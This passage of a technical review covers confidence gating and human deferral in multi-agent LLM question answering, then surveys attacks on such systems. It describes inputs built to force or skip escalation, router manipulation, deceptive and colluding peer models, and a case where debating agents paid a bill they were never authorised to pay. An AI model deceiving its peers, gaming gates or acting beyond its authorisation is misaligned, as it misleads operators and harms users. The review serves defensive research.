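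The researchers advise recording the votes before the agents interact and using those votes to decide when to defer to a person. This requires no extra step, since the protocol already collects them. They also suggest having the agents consult each other only when their independent answers disagree. A version that stopped after the first votes if they were unanimous came within 0.4 points of the full protocol's accuracy, with 4.5 to 7.0 calls per question instead of nine.

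Another version, a confidence-gated system, accepted the self-consistency answer if at least four of five samples agreed and consulted otherwise. On MedQA it consulted on 5% to 29% of the questions and scored 1.2 to 4.2 points higher than consulting every time, but no higher than self-consistency alone. Across both benchmarks, it clearly beat self-consistency only once, by 2 points with Llama 3.1 8B on the Vietnamese questions.

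The first votes detect errors only moderately well, with an AUROC of 62% to 69%. Agreement among the five self-consistency samples was better at detecting errors in the self-consistency answers, at 66% to 78%, although a higher temperature setting made those samples more varied. The study covers one round of consultation with models of up to 70 billion parameters and no long reasoning, so stronger models might give up correct answers less often.

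### Unanimous from the start, and wrong

Counting votes can't catch errors that every agent makes from the start, and 10% of Qwen3-32B's unanimous first answers on MedQA were such errors.

In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) developed a method called ProbeGuard for these cases. They tested it in October on a system that samples eight answers from one model. If the answers differ, the system retrieves documents and tries again, for up to eight rounds. With Qwen3-8B, all eight first-round answers agreed on 746 MedQA questions, and the agreed answer was wrong on 100 of them (13.4%). Unanimous first-round answers were wrong on 22.3% of such questions in MedMCQA and 79.0% in MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level questions.

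ProbeGuard adds two signals for unanimous votes. One is rationale semantic entropy, which measures whether the eight explanations support one another. A program extracts the concluding sentences of each explanation, and a small language model estimates the probability that one conclusion implies another. If A implies B with probability 0.9 but B implies A with only 0.4, the pair scores 0.4. The final score is the average over all 28 pairs, so despite the name, a higher score means more support. This assumes that a model's reasons stay the same when its answer rests on real knowledge but change each time when it is repeating a misconception.

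This score had an AUROC of only 59% on MedQA. One possible reason is that concluding sentences often just restate the chosen option, as in the paper's example, and leave out the reasons the score is meant to compare.

The other signal comes from a counter-evidence probe:

1. The model writes two to four search queries for evidence against its own answer.
2. The system retrieves up to eight documents.
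3. The model answers eight more times with the documents in the prompt, which tells it to change its answer only if the evidence warrants it.
4. The keep rate is the share of new answers that match the original one.

In one case, a patient who had spent a week in hospital after a stroke developed pneumonia. All eight answers named *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, the usual cause outside hospital. After the probe's queries about infections caught in hospital, all eight new answers correctly named *Staphylococcus aureus*.

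Such reversals were more common when the majority answer was wrong, occurring in 14.0% to 26.5% of those cases across three benchmarks, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of cases where it was right. The content of the documents seems to cause the reversals. On MedQA, the same instruction without documents changed no majority answers, and unrelated documents changed only 1% of the wrong ones.

Reversals are still too rare to use alone as a deferral rule. On MedQA, the probe reversed 14 of the 100 wrong answers and about 27 of the 646 right ones. Deferring those 41 questions would lower the error rate on the rest only from 13.4% to 12.2%. The keep rate also counts partial changes, and combining it with the rationale score gave an AUROC of 68.5%.

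However, the average log-probability of the model's own text reached 68.0% on the same unanimous questions without extra computation. All three signals together reached 73.0%. The probe took a median of 114 seconds per question, compared with 72 seconds to answer the question, so log-probability is worth trying first. It should be used only on unanimous votes, though, because it did worse than guessing over all MedQA questions.

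### Same answer, different reasons

Models can also agree on an answer while giving different reasons for it. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) asked six models, including GPT-4o mini, MedGemma 27B and MiniMax-M2.5, to answer 150 MedQA questions in September and list the clinical concepts behind each answer. On average, any two models gave the same answer 81.2% of the time, but their lists overlapped by only 8.8%. MiniMax and MedGemma agreed on 94% of answers, and their lists overlapped by 9.3%.

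The overlap is the number of shared concepts divided by the number of distinct concepts across both lists. If each model lists five concepts and they share one, the overlap is 1/9, or 11%. An average of 8.8% means two models typically shared less than one concept.

This is weaker evidence of different reasoning than it appears. When the researchers asked the same model the same question ten times, the concepts it listed overlapped by only 3% to 14%. Either a model's stated reasons change from one run to the next, or the measure treats different wordings of a concept as different concepts. Either way, a gate that required models to list the same concepts would defer almost every question.

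Bolla and colleagues also removed each listed concept from the question and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. They interpret the other concepts as reasons the model cited but didn't need, though they acknowledge that the question may still contain other clues to the same diagnosis. This could also explain their surprising result that removing a concept changed right answers less often than wrong ones, because a right answer may have several clues in its favour.

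Debate can make explanations look more consistent than they are. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, found that after agents had read one another's responses, their explanations contradicted each other less but also had less content in common. Some agents gave an answer with no reasoning, which suggests that they were copying. Requiring agents to respond to each of the others' claims produced more overlap, partly because an agent has to repeat a claim to respond to it.

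### Setting a threshold for a tolerated error rate

In this invented example, a hospital uses a panel of five models and will accept errors in at most 10% of the answers the panel returns. It wants 95% confidence that the system meets this limit, so it runs the panel on 300 escalated questions with known answers and records the votes before any discussion.

| Return the answer if | Answers returned | Wrong | Measured error rate | Chance of so few errors at a true rate of 10% |
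| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five models agree | 120 | 4 | 3.3% | 0.6% |
| At least four agree | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 3.2% |
| Always | 300 | 27 | 9.0% | 32% |

The last column is the binomial probability of seeing *E* errors or fewer among *n* answers if each had a 10% chance of being wrong:

P(Bin(*n*, 0.10) ≤ *E*)

If the system returns every answer, its measured error rate is below 10%. But a system with a true error rate of 10% would do at least this well about a third of the time, so the hospital can't rule out that the true rate is that high.

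Trying several rules also gives luck several chances. To allow for this, the hospital divides its 5% risk of a mistake by the number of rules, which leaves 1.7% for each. Only the unanimous rule passes, so the system returns 120 answers and defers 180. (The threshold example for the first gate left out this correction, so its confidence was somewhat overstated.)

Choosing the rule on one set of questions and checking it on another avoids the correction. If the hospital had chosen the four-vote rule before seeing these 300 questions, it could have used the full 5%, and the rule would have passed at 3.2%. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes both procedures. Both work with any confidence score, but a poor score leads to more deferrals.

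ProbeGuard uses the first procedure, a version of Learn then Test. It tests 20 thresholds for questions with unanimous first votes and 20 for questions on which the answers converged later, so each of the 40 thresholds has to pass at the 0.125% level. It defers every question on which the answers never converged. With an error limit of 15%, it returned 55% of the unanimous MedQA answers on average, and 9.0% of those were wrong. The returned answers covered about 32% of all MedQA questions.

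The 15% limit is lenient, because only 13.4% of all the unanimous answers were wrong. Returning every one of them would have met the limit, although proving this would take far more labelled questions. A 10% limit is more informative. ProbeGuard could not certify any threshold for it until the researchers added more calibration questions. It then returned 22% of the unanimous answers, and 6.5% of those were wrong.

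Like the guarantees for the first gate, this one assumes that new questions resemble the labelled ones. Specifically, new and labelled questions must be independent draws from the same distribution within each group, so a hospital has to calibrate on its own cases and recalibrate when those cases change.

Even when the assumption holds, the limit applies to the group as a whole, not to each specialty. In emergency medicine, 19.1% of the returned answers were wrong, above the 15% limit. That figure comes from only 42 unanimous questions, but the models got 26% of those wrong before any deferral, about twice the average. A hospital could set a separate threshold for emergency medicine if it had enough labelled cases.

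With two gates, the hospital also has to add up the errors that each lets through. Suppose that, of 1,000 questions, the first gate returns 700 answers with 4% wrong, and the second returns 200 with 10% wrong. That makes 28 + 20 = 48 wrong answers, or 4.8% of all questions and 5.3% of the answers returned. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides a total error budget among the stages and tests each stage on separate data to show which one exceeds its share. Its main comparison allowed wrong answers on up to 45% of all questions, so it demonstrates the accounting but not a system fit for medicine.

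### Giving the reviewer a shortlist

A system that defers a question to a person can also send a shortlist of plausible answers. In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B debated ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro over four rounds. Each model gave a probability for every option, and the system averaged them. Like ConfAgents, it then used conformal prediction to keep only the plausible options, but when several remained, it sent the shortlist to a person.

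Debate often produced false agreement here too. Of the 1,963 questions on which the models first disagreed, 469 (24%) ended with all three giving the same wrong answer. Across all 4,158 test questions, the models gave 586 wrong and 3,434 right unanimous answers. The system kept more than one option for 81.9% of these wrong answers, but also for 31.9% of the right ones. If all the answers with more than one option went to a reviewer, that person would have to check about 1,575 unanimous answers to catch 480 errors. About 4% of the remaining unanimous answers would be wrong, compared with 15% of all unanimous answers if none were reviewed.

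So the models' stated probabilities can still be informative after a debate, even though the number of matching votes is not. Even without the conformal method, deferring whenever the highest average probability was below 0.95 caught 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and deferred 26.8% of the right ones. The conformal method adds the shortlist, which is guaranteed to contain the right answer about 95% of the time, averaged over all questions.

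The method was close to useless in law, where it deferred 97.5% of the wrong unanimous answers but also 95.9% of the right ones. Only 18 unanimous answers were not deferred, and four of them were wrong. The shortlists averaged 6.9 of the ten options, which would hardly help a lawyer. Results for health questions were in between. The method deferred 88.1% of the wrong unanimous answers and 69.3% of the right ones, and its shortlists had about four options.

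### Counting the reviewer's errors

Human reviewers also make mistakes. *READY or Not* (2026) argues that a deferral rate can't show whether a system is acceptable, because it doesn't measure what happens to the deferred cases. The paper therefore evaluates the system and its human reviewers together.

The counts for Qwen3-32B show why this matters. Without deferral, the system makes 167 errors per 1,000 questions. Suppose a reviewer gets 70% of the 200 deferred questions right, and so makes 60 errors. If the system defers on the first votes, it would have got 85 of those questions wrong, so the reviewer reduces the total to 142. If it defers on the votes after consultation, it would have got only 43 of them wrong, and the same reviewer raises the total to 184. In that case, the reviewer would have to be right on more than 78.5% of the deferred questions to improve on the system. (A real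 reviewer might do better on the second set, which is easier for the model.)

Seeing the system's answer can also make a reviewer less accurate. Wang, Wang and Yang cite a randomised trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model reduced physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the physicians had been trained to use AI. A test of the second gate should therefore show reviewers the same answers, votes and shortlists they would see in practice.

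## What if a peer or a question is hostile?

Most of the results so far concern honest questions and peers that are at worst mistaken. A public system must also handle people who want it to fail, or to spend more on their questions than it should. They can attack each part of a gated system in a different way.

| Part | Who could interfere | Possible effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gate | A user, or anyone who supplied a document or image that goes in with the question | Needless escalation, or false confidence that skips the panel |
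| One peer | Whoever runs that model, writes its instructions or controls the documents it reads | A persuasive wrong answer to any escalated question |
| Final reasoner | Whoever writes its instructions | Any answer at all |

A panel cannot make up for a hostile final reasoner. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested debates among five agents in which a coordinating model assigns the task and writes the final answer. When the coordinator was told to ignore the agents and return a wrong answer, it did so on every question the system had previously got right. In CURE, the final reasoner is also the primary model, so anyone who controlled it would also control the accepted answers.

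### Questions that force an escalation

A user who wants the best available answer benefits when the system escalates every question, but the operator pays for the extra calls. *Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) showed that users could exploit this in cascades that answer questions about images. A small Gemma 4 or Qwen3-VL model answered first, and a much larger one took over if confidence was low. The researchers altered the images to lower the small model's confidence while keeping the content readable. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions, the small Gemma model's average answer probability fell from 0.87 to 0.04. Nearly every question then went to the larger model, even at thresholds that would escalate only a small share of ordinary questions. On another benchmark, the cascade's accuracy rose from 74% to 90%.

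The same images lowered answer probability, raised perplexity and reduced agreement between samples, so a different confidence signal would not have helped. Compressing the images or adding noise before the small model saw them did not restore normal behaviour either. The attack required access to the internal probabilities of the small model or a closely related one, so a gate built on an open model is more exposed.

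In a panel of equally capable models, forced escalation lowers accuracy and raises costs. If every question in the earlier worked example went to the panel, the average cost would rise from 17.5 to 40 per question and the gain in accuracy would disappear.

Text questions can have the same effect. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) tested four routers that choose between a weaker and a stronger model from the question alone. Depending on the router and benchmark, the stronger model received 43% to 81% of the original questions but 88% to 100% of the altered ones. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) raised the token costs of cascades by up to 149% and their running time by up to 109%.

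### Questions that slip past the gate

False confidence is more dangerous, because a wrong answer that passes the gate gets no further check. When Sun and colleagues designed inputs to cause wrong answers instead of higher costs, accuracy fell by 84.6% in the worst of 33 cascades. Most cascades of this kind use a separate small model as the gate. Misleading only the first model often fails, because the gate rejects the poor answer and a stronger model corrects it. The damaging inputs therefore had to mislead both the first model and the gate. If the primary model judges its own confidence, as in CURE, an attacker has to mislead only one model.

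Attackers usually find it harder to prevent an escalation than to force one. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried both attacks on the same four routers. The table shows how many grade-school maths questions changed route when the attacker could see the router's scores.

| Router | Moved to the stronger model | Moved to the weaker model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BERT classifier | 98.6% | 74.2% |
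| Matrix factorisation | 99.2% | 94.8% |
| Similarity to past questions | 89.6% | 71.4% |
| Fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 85.8% | 10.4% |

The researchers suggest that extra text tends to make a question look more complex, which favours the stronger model. Steering questions to the weaker model instead can do serious damage. With the matrix-factorisation router, it cut the system's score from 38% to 15%, almost down to the weaker model's 14%.

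These routers don't use any model's answer, so they are only a rough guide to gates that use the primary model's confidence. But *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that hostile inputs can also seriously distort a model's stated confidence.

Some routers misdirect harmful questions even when the questions haven't been specially altered. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2026), a peer-reviewed test of three research routers and two commercial ones, found that the routers often chose a model by the type of question rather than its difficulty. One router sent every coding and mathematics question, however easy, to the strongest model, but sent attempts to get around safety training to weaker models, which are more likely to comply.

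### One deceptive peer among seven models

A hostile user affects only the questions that user asks, but a hostile peer can influence every question the gate escalates. In *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025) measured the damage hostile peers can do in a mixture of agents. Three models answered, three more read those answers and wrote their own, and a seventh wrote the final response. The models, mainly Llama 3.1, Mixtral 8x22B and WizardLM-2, are now old.

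One test used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages, mostly stories. The final model had no access to the passage, so it had to rely on the other models' arguments. The honest models had the right answer. The deceptive model received a wrong answer and argued for it and against the right one.

Accuracy fell most when each model saw only part of the passage. The system scored 92.8% with honest models, but one deceptive model in the second layer reduced this to 44.3%, close to the 37.9% that the final model scored without help. Accuracy fell much less when every model had the whole passage, from 97.4% to 87.8% with Llama 3.1 70B as the final model.

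On AlpacaEval 2.0, one deceptive model in a mixture lowered the mixture's win rate from 49.2% to 37.9%. The final model alone scored 38.1%, so the deception cancelled the whole benefit of using a mixture.

The reading test favours the deceiver because the final model can't check anything. The final reasoner in a gated system sees the question, but it may not be able to check much on escalated questions either. Losing a peer would do much less harm than keeping a deceptive one. When the researchers removed the deceptive model's answer, along with its part of the passage, accuracy rose by 15 to 45 points.

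They also tried four defences that need no labelled examples. The most successful groups the three second-layer answers by similarity of meaning and discards the smaller group. Two others have the final model answer once for each possible subset of the three, so that some of its answers are based only on honest peers' answers.

| Defence against one deceptive model | Calls to the final model | QuALITY | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
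| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 44% | 37.9% |
| Discard the odd one out | 1 | 82% | 50.2% |
| Answer from every subset, then combine the larger group | 8 | 80% | 50.1% |
| Answer from every subset, then vote | 7 | 61% | not applicable |
| Tell the final model which answer is the odd one out | 1 | 55% | not applicable |

Two of the defences recovered the whole loss on AlpacaEval 2.0 and most of it on QuALITY, but these scores all come from systems under attack. With honest peers, the best defence would still discard one of the three answers to every question, sometimes the only right one. If two of the three were deceptive, it would probably discard the honest answer.

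### Newer models and trained attackers

Stronger models resist simple deception much better. When three of the five agents in the *MADBench* tests colluded on the same wrong answer, 28.3% of right final answers became wrong with GPT-4o in every role, compared with 6.9% for GPT-5 and 3.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The GPT-6 Astra figure represents only about 2 of 61 questions. A single hostile agent changed 14.8% of GPT-4o's right answers to wrong ones.

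A plain vote would have done far worse against three colluding agents, because they held the majority on every question. The coordinator could compare the evidence behind each answer instead of counting votes. In one case, three agents had read forged documents that named Clarke as the answer, while the other two had clean sources and answered Clauser. The coordinator correctly chose Clauser.

At most 3.3% of the honest agents that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one during the debate. But agents that can act as well as answer were easier to mislead in a group than alone. In a task that authorised only a change of address, a tampered file led to a bill. A single agent read the bill but didn't pay it. In the debate, two of five agents first recommended paying, then all five did, and the coordinator sent the money.

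Those agents followed written instructions to mislead. In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) instead trained an attacker to mislead three larger, honest Qwen3.5-9B agents in debates on MMLU-Pro questions. Without an attacker, the honest agents' final answers were right 68.9% of the time. An untrained attacker lowered this to 61.0%, and the trained one to 25.4%. The low figures for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra may understate what a trained attacker could do to them.

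### What the defences cost when nobody attacks

Most questions in most systems will be honest, so a defence has to be judged by what it does to them as well. Ju and colleagues measured both sides for the same agents:

| Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, one trained attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Numerical filter (W-MSR) | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Rely on agents' own confidence (CP-WBFT) | 67.9% | 32.3% |
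| Each agent scores the others' answers (SAC) | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial training | 71.3% | 68.8% |

The three filters barely reduced accuracy on honest debates, but they recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the attacker. Adversarial training, which teaches agents to prefer the answer they would have given without the attacker, recovered nearly all of it and also worked against a different attacker. However, the operator must be able to train the models, which is often impossible with commercial ones. The researchers also didn't retrain the attacker against the improved agents.

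Relying on a peer's stated confidence is especially risky, because a hostile peer can always claim to be certain. Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this with seven agents, one of which gave poor answers with a stated confidence of 1.0. On 30 commonsense questions, the honest GPT-5 agents' accuracy fell from 85% to 17%. With SAC, in which each agent scores the answers it receives and drops the worst, their accuracy fell only from 83% to 82%. The medical system EMRC is partly vulnerable to this attack, because it combines each model's stated confidence with its past accuracy.

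However, SAC takes *n*(1 + 2*T*) model calls for *n* agents and *T* rounds, which is 91 calls for seven agents and six rounds. It can also be unnecessary. In a test on competition mathematics, four GPT-5.6 Sol agents started with the right answer to every problem and faced three hostile agents. After six rounds of SAC, the honest agents were right on 93% of problems. A plain vote on the seven agents' first answers would have been right on all of them.

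**Independent votes.** Recording the votes before the models exchange anything, already advisable for deciding when to defer, is therefore also the cheapest protection against a hostile peer, which is left with nothing but its own vote. That vote still matters, as a calculation for five models with independent errors and two possible answers shows:

| Accuracy of each honest model | Vote of five honest models | Vote with one always wrong |
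| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| 60% | 68.3% | 47.5% |

The loss is larger in the second row, which is closer to what a panel faces on escalated questions. Guarantees from older work on unreliable computer networks don't remove this problem. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that these guarantees assume predictable, verifiable members and a fixed number of faulty ones.

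**Limits on influence.** Equal votes prevent one member from deciding the result, but they lose the benefit of giving better models more weight. Strict agreement rules give every member a veto. If the hospital in the earlier example returned only unanimous answers, one peer that always dissented would send all 300 escalated questions to the doctors instead of 180. Passing on only the answer letters, as CURE does, also prevents a hostile peer from supporting its answer with persuasive arguments.

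**Checking against evidence** can defeat even a hostile majority, as in the Clauser case, if some of the sources are clean. It takes extra time, as does the counter-evidence probe described earlier. Giving peers separate sources, which Farajiamiri and colleagues suggested for honest errors, would also limit how many peers one forged document reaches, but it requires more searching than a single shared search.

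Zhang and colleagues' input filter caught all the known routing attacks they tried and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5% of harmless questions on average. If one question in a thousand is hostile, that could mean about 25 false alarms for each hostile question caught. The filter blocks the questions it flags, but a medical service would do better to send them to a person. Detecting a hostile peer is harder. A model that read the debate transcripts identified the trained attacker in only 13% of debates, and it accused an agent in 20.5% of debates that had no attacker.

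Recording every gate decision takes little effort and can help detect questions built to force escalation. If a system receives 1,000 questions a day and normally escalates 250, that number would typically vary by about 14 by chance, so an alarm set at 291 would rarely go off by accident. If a tenth of the questions were built to force escalation, the count would rise to about 325 and set off the alarm. If only a twentieth were, it would rise to about 288 and usually would not. Counting by user is more sensitive, because 20 escalations in a row from one account would be very unlikely by chance. Ordinary changes in the mix of subjects can also set off the alarm, especially if the gate reacts to the type of question, as the routers in Kassem and colleagues' study did.

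The escalation rate is nearly useless for detecting a few questions that wrongly pass the gate. Sending a random 2% of accepted answers to the panel can catch some of them, but it would miss most attacks on a single question. In the worked example, this check would add about 3% to the system's cost.

Operators should also be careful about training a new gate on these logs. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that if a router learns from past outcomes, someone could bias its next version by submitting many chosen questions.
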